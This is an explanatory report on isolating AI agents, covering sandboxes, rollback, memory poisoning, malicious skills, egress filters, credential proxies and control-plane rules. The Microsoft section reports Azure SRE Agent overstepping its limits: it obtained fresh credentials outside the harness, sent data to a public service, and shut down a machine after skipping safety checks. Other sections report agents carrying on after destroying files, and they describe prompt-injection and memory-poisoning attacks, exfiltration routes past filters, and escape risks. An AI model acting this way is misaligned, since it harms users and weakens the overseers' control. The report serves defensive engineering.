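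A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor runs this kernel in a special mode that lets it manage the virtual machine's programs and memory but keeps it from reaching any memory outside. A hypervisor, the software that controls this mode, takes over whenever the guest needs something from outside the virtual machine.

In a virtual machine, dmesg returns the guest kernel's log without sending a request to the host. For the write, the guest kernel finds notes.txt, checks the permissions and sends the data to a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, writes the data to a large file that stands in for that disk, and the host's kernel then stores it on the physical disk. If notes.txt is in a folder shared with the host, the request goes to a file-sharing program instead, which changes the host's own copy.

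A virtual machine's boundary depends on the processor's virtualisation features, the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor with its emulated devices, and any file-sharing program. A flaw in the guest kernel alone isn't enough to let an agent escape to the host. The boundary still depends partly on the host's kernel, because on Linux the usual hypervisor, KVM, is part of it. But the guest can reach that kernel only through a few narrow routes, whereas a container can make hundreds of different system calls.

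A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual devices removed. Developers removed them mainly to make it start faster and use less memory, but this also removed code that could contain flaws. Operators often run a container inside the microVM. An attacker who breaks out of that container is still inside the virtual machine, as IDLab's *Trusting your containers* (2023) points out. Kata Containers, an open-source project, automates this setup by starting a microVM with its own kernel for containers that Docker would otherwise run directly on the host.

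On macOS and Windows, container software usually runs all Linux containers inside one Linux virtual machine, because they need a Linux kernel. An agent that escapes its container is then still inside that virtual machine, not in macOS or Windows. However, it would find the user's other containers there, and possibly host folders that the software shares with the virtual machine.

### Docker Sandboxes

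Docker, whose software made containers popular, sells a product that gives each agent its own microVM. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes the product's design most fully. A member of the company's programme for expert users wrote it, drawing on the product's documentation.

Coding agents often need to build and run containers. This is done by a background program called the Docker engine, or daemon. The host's engine normally runs as root and will start a container with any host folder attached, so an agent with access to it effectively controls the host. Running a second engine inside an ordinary container usually requires the privileged option. According to Docker's documentation, containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon".

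Docker puts a complete, private Docker engine inside each microVM. When the agent builds an image or starts a container, its request goes to this private engine, which has no connection to the containers on the host. Images the agent downloads stay in the microVM and disappear when the user deletes it. Two sandboxes can't share image layers, so each downloads its own copy. Docker accepts this waste for the sake of separation.

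Docker uses its own virtual machine monitor rather than Amazon's Firecracker. The monitor relies on the hypervisor that each operating system provides: Apple's Hypervisor framework on a Mac, the Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows and KVM on Linux. The code that must be free of faults therefore differs by operating system, and a flaw in one hypervisor would not necessarily affect users of the others.

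Inside the microVM, the agent is root and can use sudo. This is the opposite of Tianon's advice, but the reasoning is sound. A hardened container restricts the agent's actions, whereas Docker's design allows them and confines their effects to the microVM. Tianon's settings make the file system read-only and remove root's powers, so an agent that constantly has to install packages would be almost useless unless its operator put every tool into the image beforehand.

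Docker's claim that gVisor did not solve the problem of giving an agent its own engine is less convincing, because Perot and Chen had published a working Docker engine inside gVisor about six weeks earlier. The documentation's remark is fair for ordinary containers, but a microVM is not the only solution.

NanoClaw, a small open-source agent framework with 15 core source files, adopted the product in March 2026. Docker (2026) announced that each NanoClaw agent would run in a disposable microVM with only the user's project folder attached. Docker said an agent could then run with its permission prompts switched off, because the effects would be "fully confined" and the host would remain untouched. This is overstated, because the project folder is on the host and the agent can change it. Docker was franker in a longer account two months later, treating the shared folder as the main gap in the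 design because the user may later run what the agent has written there. Docker keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but the agent needs access to the shared folder to do its job.

### How much boundary an agent needs

In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorized, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC advised always running agents in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources they can reach. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be an isolated, disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

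The NCSC also warned organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommended "robust sandboxes" for higher-risk deployments, because agents could find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape. As reported, the advice covers mainly what a sandbox should restrict and does not specify whether an ordinary container is robust enough.

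The NCSC issued separate guidance on containers in February 2024. According to LexisNexis (2024), it covered how to build and run images securely and how to ensure they include only trusted software. Vetting an image cannot cover the programs that an agent writes and installs after the container has started.

Microsoft recognises a Windows container as a security boundary only when a hypervisor isolates it, according to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022). Xebia similarly describes containers in general as packaging units with some isolation around them, and advises against treating hostile code the same way as a trusted internal service.

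All of this concerns hostile or untrusted code, but much of the damage that agents do is accidental. If the operator has attached only a copy of one project, a plain container confines a mistake to that copy as reliably as a virtual machine would. Even the accident with the 614 junctions would have been hard to repeat in such a container. The Linux equivalent of a junction is a symbolic link, which stores a path. The kernel looks up that path in the container's own file tree, so a link cannot reach a host folder that the operator has not attached.

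Configuring a container well takes only a little effort. Tianon's example command runs the program as an ordinary user with every capability dropped, sudo disabled and all files read-only except a temporary folder. Xebia adds limits on memory and processor use, and specifies the image by its digest. These settings need no new software and would stop much of what a clumsy attacker might try through prompt injection.

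NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* supports this order of priorities. The company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, treats three controls as mandatory against prompt injection: limiting network access, blocking writes outside the project folder and blocking writes to configuration files. The team recommends a separate kernel but does not require it. Prompt injection can do most of its harm through access that the operator has granted, and stronger isolation doesn't remove that access.

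Containers are harder to justify when agents have less supervision. Docker proposes choosing the boundary by how much the operator trusts the code: hardened containers for agents whose every step a developer reviews, and microVMs for agents that work alone. Docker sells a microVM product, but the principle is reasonable. An unsupervised agent may run malicious packages for hours before anyone looks, and if it has an aim of its own, it can use that time to search for a kernel flaw. How often capable models succeed at this has to be measured.

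The table assumes that the operator attaches the same folders and allows the same network access in each case. The agent can misuse these folders and this network access with any of the four boundaries.

| Boundary | What the agent shares with the host | What must be free of exploitable faults | Which sources of bad behaviour it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with administrator rights on the host | The whole kernel, and usually the number of the root user | All kernel code that permitted calls can reach, the container software and its settings | Mistakes, if well configured |
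| Rootless container | The whole kernel, but not the host's root user | The same, including the kernel's translation of user numbers | Mistakes, and injected instructions under supervision |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, through a limited set of calls | gVisor and the kernel code that it uses | Mistakes, injected instructions and most malicious software |
| MicroVM | The processor, the hypervisor and a few imitation devices | Those three, the monitor and any file-sharing program | All of these, and the strongest of the four against deliberate overreach |

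## What a reset removes and what survives it

An agent can destroy everything inside its own environment, even behind the strongest of these boundaries. The operator can respond by discarding the environment or restoring it to an earlier state. How much that repairs depends on where the agent's changes ended up.

### One task from request to deletion

OpenSandbox is an open-source system that creates and manages isolated environments for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes a coding agent copying a code repository and running the tests in OpenSandbox.

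The agent, or the program coordinating it, requests an environment with a particular configuration. OpenSandbox's server checks the request and passes it to Docker or to Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. That system then creates the environment in the background. A small program called execd runs inside the environment. It receives the agent's commands to clone the repository, install libraries, edit files and run tests, and sends back the results along with measurements of memory and processor use. OpenSandbox deletes the environment when the work is complete or its expiry time arrives.

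Before the environment expires, the coordinating program can read the finished files through execd, or the agent can upload them to a server. Everything else disappears with the environment, so if it expires in the middle of a long job, unsaved work is lost along with any malware. OpenSandbox lets callers renew an environment, presumably to prevent this loss of work.

Callers can also pause an environment, resume it and take a snapshot of it. An operator therefore has a choice of policies.

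### Starting afresh, going back or carrying on

The simplest policy is to create a new environment for every task, so that nothing one task leaves in its environment can affect the next. But the agent has to reinstall its extra tools each time, and a mistake in the last minute of a three-hour job can force it to start over.

With snapshots, the operator or the harness saves the environment at intervals and restores an earlier copy when something goes wrong. Under the third policy, the environment keeps running for weeks with its files, settings and memory intact. This suits a personal assistant, which becomes more useful as it records more about its owner. But it also brings back the problem of the hand-configured machine, because after a month nobody can tell which differences from the image are deliberate.

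A snapshot from which an agent can resume has to include running programs as well as files. As *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains, restoring only the files leaves any program still running dependent on file contents that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the programs leaves them working with files that have since changed. Docker's command for saving a container saves only the files, so the programs have to start again.

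DeltaBox, a sandbox built by Dong and colleagues, saves files by freezing the container's writable layer and putting an empty one on top, and restores them by switching layers. It saves running programs by keeping a frozen copy in memory, and restores them by starting a new process from that copy. On a set of software-repair tasks, saving took 10.83 milliseconds, all while the agent was waiting for its model, and restoring took 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same tasks, two existing sandboxes were slower: E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore, and CubeSandbox took 840 and 644. The difference matters for software that tries many approaches and undoes the ones that fail, but an operator undoing one accident would hardly notice a second's delay.

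Starting again can work better than returning to a saved state. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, five programming tasks and five attempts at each, with a budget of one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt. One method spent the budget on fresh starts, and the other restored promising snapshots from failed runs. The fresh-start method succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts, and the snapshot method succeeded in 6. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the experiment used, so the result does not favor the employer's product.

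Restoring a snapshot also restored the mistakes in it, and the next agent tended to edit around a wrong decision instead of reconsidering it. The next agent also lacked its predecessor's understanding of the task. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh start used about 90,000. The result reversed on a task that Graviet and Shah designed to keep progress in a database outside the code repository. Four of five attempts from snapshots succeeded, while none did from fresh starts or restored code changes. The evidence is limited to five tasks and one cheap model, but an operator could reasonably start afresh when the useful progress is all in the code and restore a snapshot when it isn't.

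### Deciding when to roll back

A snapshot is useful only if someone or something notices the damage. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, automated the decision to restore by treating each command like a database transaction. The sandbox copies the working folder before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command reports failure. It restored the folder in all 20 failed cases. Copying a 250-megabyte project added 1.82 seconds to an installation that normally took 4.69 seconds, an increase of 39 per cent, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 per cent.

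The perfect recovery rate covers only commands that report failure. A command that deletes the wrong folder reports success, so the sandbox discards the copy. Agents often miss such damage too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the cases where the chance of recovery was known, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, so the share of all incidents that cause permanent loss is probably lower.

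Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files each command has changed, and lets it return to an earlier point. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them because YoloFS was holding them back. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less.

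This design seems better than Yan's because it doesn't depend on a command or an agent reporting its own mistake. It does depend on the user reading the list of changes before accepting them.

### The three things that remain

All these methods act on the environment, so after a reset three kinds of thing remain:

- the persistent state, meaning whatever the operator chose to keep, such as memory, settings and installed add-ons
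- changes that the agent made at outside services
- information that has already left.

Suppose a firm has an agent that handles its correspondence, and the operator takes a snapshot at 9:00. At 9:30 the agent reads an email containing an injected instruction and follows it. It adds a false entry to the system's list of trusted web certificates and writes in its memory file that the owner wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. Then it opens the firm's mailbox, which is on a provider's server, deletes twelve messages and forwards two invoices to the attacker. The operator notices at 10:00.

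| What the agent did | New environment from the image | Return to the nine o'clock snapshot | Restart of a long-lived environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered a system file | Repaired | Repaired | Still altered |
| Altered a memory file inside the environment | False note gone, with all other notes | False note gone, with any good notes made since nine | Still altered |
| Altered a memory file in an attached folder | Still altered | Still altered | Still altered |
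| Deleted twelve messages | Still deleted | Still deleted | Still deleted |
| Forwarded two invoices | The stranger has them | The stranger has them | The stranger has them |

Rolling back restores the system file but never the mailbox. It restores the agent's memory only if the memory file is stored in the part of the system that is rolled back. Operators who start a new container for each task usually have to keep memory in an attached folder, because it would otherwise be lost each time, and an ordinary container snapshot doesn't include that folder. Similarly, bootc leaves /var unchanged when it returns a whole machine to an earlier image, so memory stored there isn't restored.

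*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person restoring it must already be able to write it back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The certificate list meets all three conditions. The deleted messages may meet them if they are still in the mailbox's bin. The invoices fail the last condition, so restoring a backup cannot fully undo them.

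Even a successful restoration can erase changes that someone else has made to the file since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then had a person change it. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the person's work every time. Merging the two sets of changes preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the procedure left the decision to a person.

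Some changes at an outside service can be undone by an opposite action, such as deleting a calendar entry that the program created or putting back the old values in a database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that places a program between the agent and such services. Before the agent changes a database row, for instance, this program saves the original. A rollback then restores the local files and processes from a snapshot and carries out the opposite actions at the services. On system and database administration tasks, the system added 1 to 3 per cent to completion time, which is very little given what it can undo. Undoing a change at a service works only if the service has a suitable opposite action and that action succeeds.

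Some actions cannot be compensated for afterwards. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether an operator can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last kind. It gives the example that "an email sent cannot be unsent". Such actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents use to reach files and services. They judged that 203 did more than read, and put 115 of those in the most severe of their five classes, which includes sending content to outsiders. The labels are drafts made with AI help, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, only about half stayed the same. Most of the changes raised the severity.

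A rollback can also make an agent repeat itself. If an agent pays a bill at 9:30 and is then rolled back to a 9:00 snapshot, its records show the bill as unpaid, so it may pay again. It may also regain a one-time approval it has already used. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several recent papers demonstrate the problem. The remedy is to log every action that has taken effect elsewhere and keep the log outside the snapshot. Few long-running systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

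### How one bad email can last for weeks

In the example, the false note about invoices could be worse than the two invoices already lost. The operator may find the altered certificate list, discard the container and start another from an image with the correct digest. But the new container reads the old memory file, so the harness adds the note to the conversation as something the owner wants. The next invoice then also goes to the stranger, and by that time the original email may be gone.

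In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested five memory systems that store and retrieve an agent's experience in different ways. Some extract short facts from each session, and others keep linked notes or a graph of relationships. The agent worked through a sequence of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, starting each with an empty conversation and carrying over only its memory. In the first task, the researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result. They then checked, without intervening again, whether the agent carried out the attacker's aim in any later task.

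The main test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. The researchers then had another model improve the malicious text for each memory system by trial and error. In a separate test, they filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began. The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least one later task went wrong. The last column comes from longer sequences that mixed the four kinds of work, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

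| Memory system | Plain malicious text | Improved text | Memory already full of harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 24.7 | 30.1 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 16.7 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 39.8 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 38.7 | 66.7 | 45.2 |

A run counts as affected in these figures even if only one later task went wrong. Across all later tasks, the plain text succeeded in 8 to 21 per cent, which is still high for a single tool result that the attacker never touched again.

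Four of the five systems stored at least part of the instruction in nearly every run. They differed more in how often they retrieved it: Graphiti did so in a third of later tasks and A-MEM in nine-tenths. A long harmless history weakened the effect because other memories competed for retrieval, and with Letta it removed the effect altogether. A new assistant with little in its memory may therefore be most at risk.

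The instruction also spread, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system recorded that session and stored the instruction in a second entry. An operator who finds and deletes the original note may leave its copies behind. Restoring the whole memory to a version from before the attack would be more reliable, but it requires dated backups and a good guess at when the attack happened, and it loses everything useful learned since.

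Preventing false memories is no easier. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports planting them in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through outside content, and finds that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), storing and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the agent less memory, but this makes the assistant less capable.

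### Add-ons that come back with every run

A malicious add-on can also keep an agent hijacked after a reset. If the operator stores the agent's OpenClaw skills in a persistent folder, every new container loads the malicious skill again. Building the skills into the image instead would only spread the malicious one to every machine that runs it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, audited ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A skill's instructions and its scripts can each look harmless when read separately. In one skill for editing presentations, the instructions required the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script sent the presentation to somebody else's server. Neither part looks suspicious alone, because mandatory backups are unremarkable and many honest scripts upload files.

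To catch such combinations, Zhao and colleagues wrote a scanner that uses a language model to translate the instructions into simple program statements and links these to the scripts. The scanner then uses fixed rules to trace whether untrusted material or private data can reach a dangerous operation. On a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it found 95.2 per cent of the malicious ones, averaged over five language models. About one in five of its alarms was false.

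They then collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub. Harmless skills vastly outnumber malicious ones in a real marketplace, so even a modest false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones. They therefore also tested the suspicious skills and examined them by hand. They confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of those collected. The real number is probably somewhat higher, since the scanner misses some.

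Earlier counts vary widely. Zhao and colleagues cite audits by two security companies. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12 per cent, and Snyk confirmed 76 among 3,984 from two marketplaces. Koi ran its audit during a large attack campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An attacker needed only one instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. The lower rate found later may reflect removals, the growth of the marketplace or a stricter definition.

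According to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, ClawHub has since begun scanning skills with VirusTotal, a measure OpenClaw itself called "not a silver bullet". Removing a skill from the marketplace doesn't by itself delete copies already installed. An operator who resets an agent after an attack therefore has to check the skills folder as well as the memory, or reinstall every skill from a reviewed version.

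### Getting the work out without a way back in

A coding agent's finished work also has to survive the reset, usually in a project folder that both the agent and the developer can write to. Docker regarded this shared folder as the main gap in its microVM design. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a simple way to close that gap with Git.

The developer attaches the code repository to the agent's environment as read-only. The agent works in its own clone, where it can delete or rewrite anything without affecting the original. At the end of the day, the developer runs a fetch command on the host, which copies the agent's commits into separate branches of the original repository and leaves the developer's own branches unchanged. The developer then reads the commits and merges a whole branch or picks individual commits.

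This protects the repository from deletion and unnoticed changes. The agent can still read all of it. If the clone is complete, that includes old versions, which may contain passwords that someone committed and later removed.

A reset does not make the agent's code safe to run. Once the developer merges the work and builds it on the laptop, the code runs outside the isolation, with the developer's access. Build scripts, test settings and the list of outside libraries can all cause programs to run, so the reviewer has to check them as well as the feature the agent was supposed to write. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a malicious library whose build script reads the user's private access key while the user sees only an ordinary build command.

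Winninger tested how well a weak reviewer, Google's small open model Gemma 4 e4b, could find 11 backdoors planted in a Python program of about 500 lines. None of the backdoors made the program's normal tests fail. The model found 6 of them with ordinary code and no extra tools. It found 10 when strict rules required each function's expected inputs and outputs to be specified in the code and a small tool showed the model the relevant documentation.

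Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and it should not carry much weight. An earlier version gave the opposite result, with the model finding five of eight faults in the ordinary code and four of eight in the strict code. The model read each function only once in that version but several times in the later one, with a different question each time, and this change may matter as much as the rules. Under every condition, the model missed a short piece of code that silently skipped any record with a certain flag. The tests passed because no record in the test data had the flag, and the faulty code looked the same in the strict code as in the ordinary code.

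## What the agent can still reach: networks, credentials and shared files

Most useful agents need several connections to the outside, and the image has no effect on what passes through them. The four most important are shared folders, the network, credentials, and tools that act on outside services. For example, if an agent's code contains a backdoor and a reviewer misses it, the backdoor reaches the developer's laptop through a folder the developer shared on purpose, even though the isolation has held.

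### Shared folders

Docker's microVM product normally shares the folder where the user starts the agent, and according to Docker's *Workspace trust*, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. Everything in the folder is readable inside the sandbox, which usually means source code but can include passwords in a settings file or a document written to mislead agents.

Some files in the folder run without the developer deliberately starting them. Docker lists build files, test settings, Git hooks and editor tasks. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at set moments, such as just before it saves a commit. Git doesn't track hooks, so a new one doesn't appear among the changes a reviewer normally reads.

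If a folder is attached read-only, the agent can't change it but can still read it. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to add a folder only when the agent needs it, because each one gives the agent more to read or change. Docker's *Workflow patterns* describes a mode in which the agent works in a private clone, much like Winninger's arrangement. It also describes sandboxes with no shared folder, where the agent sends its work to a Git server. Someone still has to review the changes, and Docker advises treating them like a proposal from an untrusted contributor. This is good advice, but it is probably hard to follow for a developer who receives twenty such proposals a day.

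### Three kinds of egress filter

Over the network, the agent receives web pages, software packages and replies from its model, any of which can contain injected instructions or malware. Every request it sends can carry data out. Egress filters differ in how much of a request they examine.

The simplest kind of network filter checks the destination's numeric address against a list. It works for any traffic and doesn't need to read the contents. But outside services change their addresses, which is why Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, calls for filtering by name. Large hosting companies also serve many unrelated sites from one address, so a rule that allows one site may allow the others too.

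A domain filter checks the destination's domain name, such as github.com. Podala Narasimha reports that Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services offer this kind of filter, while Amazon's built-in network rules don't. The owner of a permitted domain can still point it at any address, including one inside the operator's own network. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the company's sandbox system, OpenShell, deals with this by looking up each name and blocking private addresses unless the operator has declared them.

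A DNS lookup can leak a little data even if the filter refuses the connection that follows. Podala Narasimha's sample rules let an agent look up any domain name, and the lookup may reach a server that the domain's owner runs, so the name itself can carry data to that owner.

The most detailed kind of filter reads each request. A web request has a method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting, and a path that identifies the item. A rule can therefore let the agent read one repository and refuse everything else. Encryption normally hides the method and path, so the proxy (the program that forwards the agent's traffic) has to decrypt them. NVIDIA's OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, and the programs inside the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then stand in for the destination, read the request and encrypt it again. The method and path don't always show what a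 request does, because some services put the operation in the body. In GraphQL, a common query language, a lookup and a deletion can have the same method and path, so OpenShell has separate rules for GraphQL requests.

Suppose a firm lets its agent use GitHub and a remote model, and injected instructions tell the agent to send out a customer file. The table shows how each filter would treat four ways of sending the file.

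| Where the agent sends the file | Filter by address | Filter by domain | Filter by request content |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown website | Stops it, unless the site shares a permitted address | Stops it | Stops it |
| A stranger's repository on GitHub | Lets it through | Lets it through | Stops it, if the rules list the permitted repositories |
| The firm's own public repository | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless the filter recognises the file |
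| The model provider, as part of a question | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through, unless the filter recognises the file |

Letting an agent reach GitHub is risky because a domain filter treats strangers' repositories there like the firm's own. An agent that uses a remote model must also send its conversation to the model provider, and private text in a question looks much like any other text. Podala Narasimha considers this a remaining risk, to be managed through contracts with the provider and by keeping sensitive data out of the conversation.

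### A credential proxy, from placeholder to key

An agent needs a key to use a remote model and usually needs others for code or mail. If the operator puts a key inside the environment, every program there may be able to read it and send it away, including a malicious package that the agent installed a minute ago. A credential proxy keeps the key outside. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the following process:

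1. The user stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's password store.
2. Docker's software starts the sandbox with a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", where the agent expects its key.
3. The agent writes an ordinary request to its model provider and puts the placeholder in the header that identifies the sender.
4. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether the destination belongs to a service for which it has a key. If so, it replaces the header with one containing the real key.
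5. The provider accepts the key and answers, and the agent receives the answer.

The key never enters the microVM, so a program there can steal only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere, and the agent can't copy the key into its memory or a public repository. Docker documents some exceptions. A kit (a reusable set of sandbox settings) can turn the protection off for a sign-in token and send the real token into the sandbox. A user who signs in from inside a third-party agent's sandbox also leaves the real token there.

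Docker's proxy prevents an agent from stealing a user's key, but not from misusing it. Once a user has stored a GitHub key, the proxy adds it to requests to six domains, including gist.github.com, where people publish snippets of text. If the network rules allow that domain and the key permits publishing, a hijacked agent can publish a private file under the user's name without seeing the key.

Docker handles keys for SSH, an encrypted login system, similarly. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with the keys on the host but can't copy the keys. The agent can therefore still get a valid signature for a malicious code change.

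Credentials with narrower permissions reduce this risk. A GitHub token can be limited to one repository, without permission to delete it. GitHub then rejects any request that exceeds those permissions, even if an attacker controls the agent and the proxy forwards every request.

### An empty inbox and a perfect image

Tools that act on outside services can let an agent make lasting changes. With a mail tool, for example, an agent can read messages, some from strangers, send replies and delete mail. Operators can limit such a tool by restricting the permissions the service grants, offering the agent fewer operations, or requiring a person to approve some of them. Tank OS has a component, service-gator, for controlling this kind of access.

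Suppose Anna's agent is allowed to read, send and delete her mail, and she asks it to clear out old newsletters. It misjudges which messages are newsletters and permanently deletes all 9,000 messages in her inbox.

Every safeguard works as designed, yet the agent still empties Anna's inbox. The image's digest matches the approved one, and the microVM's isolation remains intact because the agent never tries to leave it. The egress filter passes the requests because the mail provider is on its list, and the credential proxy adds the key because the domain is right. The provider carries out the deletions because the key permits them. Starting the agent from a signed, sealed and bit-for-bit reproducible image would not have prevented them.

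Limiting the mail operations themselves could have helped. Anna could have given the agent a key that can't delete permanently or a tool that only archives, or she could have capped deletions at twenty an hour. A filter that refuses the DELETE method might also have worked, but some services accept bulk deletions as ordinary POST requests, so whoever writes the rule has to know the service. More broadly, Podala Narasimha concedes that although a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad, it "cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise".

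### Admission rules in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets operators put such limits in the service itself. Every change to a Kubernetes system goes through one program, the API server. The server's ordinary permissions cover types of action, so operators can use them to let an account change how many copies of a program run, but not to forbid setting the number to zero, which shuts the program down. Podala Narasimha's proposal of October 2026 adds admission rules, which the API server applies to the content of each request.

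The sample rules refuse three kinds of request from an agent:

- deleting a workload, meaning a program that Kubernetes keeps running
- reducing a workload to zero copies
- changing workloads in the agents' own part of the system or in the parts that run Kubernetes.

The rules apply to every account in the agents' part of the system, however the request arrives. An agent that bypasses its tools and calls the API server directly with a stolen agent token is still subject to them. They don't apply to people, so an administrator can still delete a workload. An agent that finds a workload unnecessary has to propose the deletion for a person to approve.

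The sample would let an agent cut fifty copies to one. A more serious gap is that it matches only accounts in the agents' part of the system. In the full design, separate tool servers make the changes, using accounts from another part. Podala Narasimha says the rules should match those accounts too, but an operator who copied the sample unchanged could leave most changes unchecked by them.

The design also places a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway examines the arguments of each call and holds some calls for human approval. It ties each approval to a hash of the exact call, so an agent can't reuse the approval for a different action. It also stores a hash of each tool's description when the operator accepts the tool, and cuts the tool off if the description later changes. This applies the idea behind image digests to text that the model reads. Podala Narasimha reports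 no measurements, such as how many attacks these layers would stop or how much they would slow an agent down.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell puts many of these controls in one written policy. The agent runs inside a sandbox, and a gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. Different programs enforce different parts of the policy, as shown in the table, which is based on NVIDIA's guidance.

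| Part of the policy | What enforces it | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Which files the agent can read or write | The kernel, through a feature called Landlock | No, only by recreating the sandbox |
| What its programs can do | The kernel, through seccomp and an account without administrator rights | No, only by recreating the sandbox |
| Which destinations it can contact | A proxy through which all its traffic must pass | Yes |
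| How it reaches its model | The same proxy, with the provider's key added outside the sandbox | Yes |

The proxy allows a connection only if a rule lists both the destination and the program making the request. An operator can let Git contact GitHub but block a script the agent has just written. The proxy hashes each program the first time it connects and refuses its later connections if the hash has changed.

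The agent can't approve its own requests. If it tries to contact an unlisted destination, the proxy blocks the attempt and shows it to the operator, who can add the destination to the policy. The approval lasts until somebody destroys the sandbox, so a destination approved for one afternoon's work can stay open for weeks.

Some of the default settings are looser than this description suggests. Unless the operator asks for inspection, the proxy checks the destination and the program but doesn't read the requests. Even with inspection on, the default mode logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode to learn what the agent normally does, then switching to the mode that blocks. This is sensible, but forbidden requests will keep going through until the operator switches. If the host's kernel lacks Landlock, the sandbox by default starts without the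 kernel's file restrictions and logs a serious warning. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start.

Hof (2026) reported in *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents* on 27 October that Red Hat was integrating OpenShell into its commercial AI platform. OpenShell's maturity is less clear. The website Starlog described it as alpha software for one developer on a laptop, but that description may be out of date, because NVIDIA's guidance also covers shared Kubernetes installations.

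### How Microsoft moved control out of the model

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems on Microsoft's cloud. In August 2026 two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, published Microsoft's account of what went wrong and how the team changed the design after a year in production.

They describe four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its access to GitHub expired during a test, the agent obtained new credentials by prompting a researcher to log in, and stored them outside the harness's control.
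- It sent a test image to a public text-recognition service because it had no tool for reading images.
- It found a customer's password, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- It shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed and the case resembled an earlier one.

In the original design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote shared one machine, so the agent could inspect the software that was supposed to control it. Microsoft moved that code and the tools into a separate microVM for each agent and kept the harness outside. The agent can install packages and start programs in the microVM, but it can't access the network rules, which block every destination the operator hasn't permitted.

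Programs in the microVM receive a stand-in for each key, as they do in Docker's product, but Microsoft's stand-ins are more limited. Each works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A stand-in for pushing code to one repository does not work for another repository or a public gist, so this design would stop the misuse possible in the Docker example. Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about where the real token goes. It states that a separate service issues the token to the tool's process, but also that the tool's code never handles tokens.

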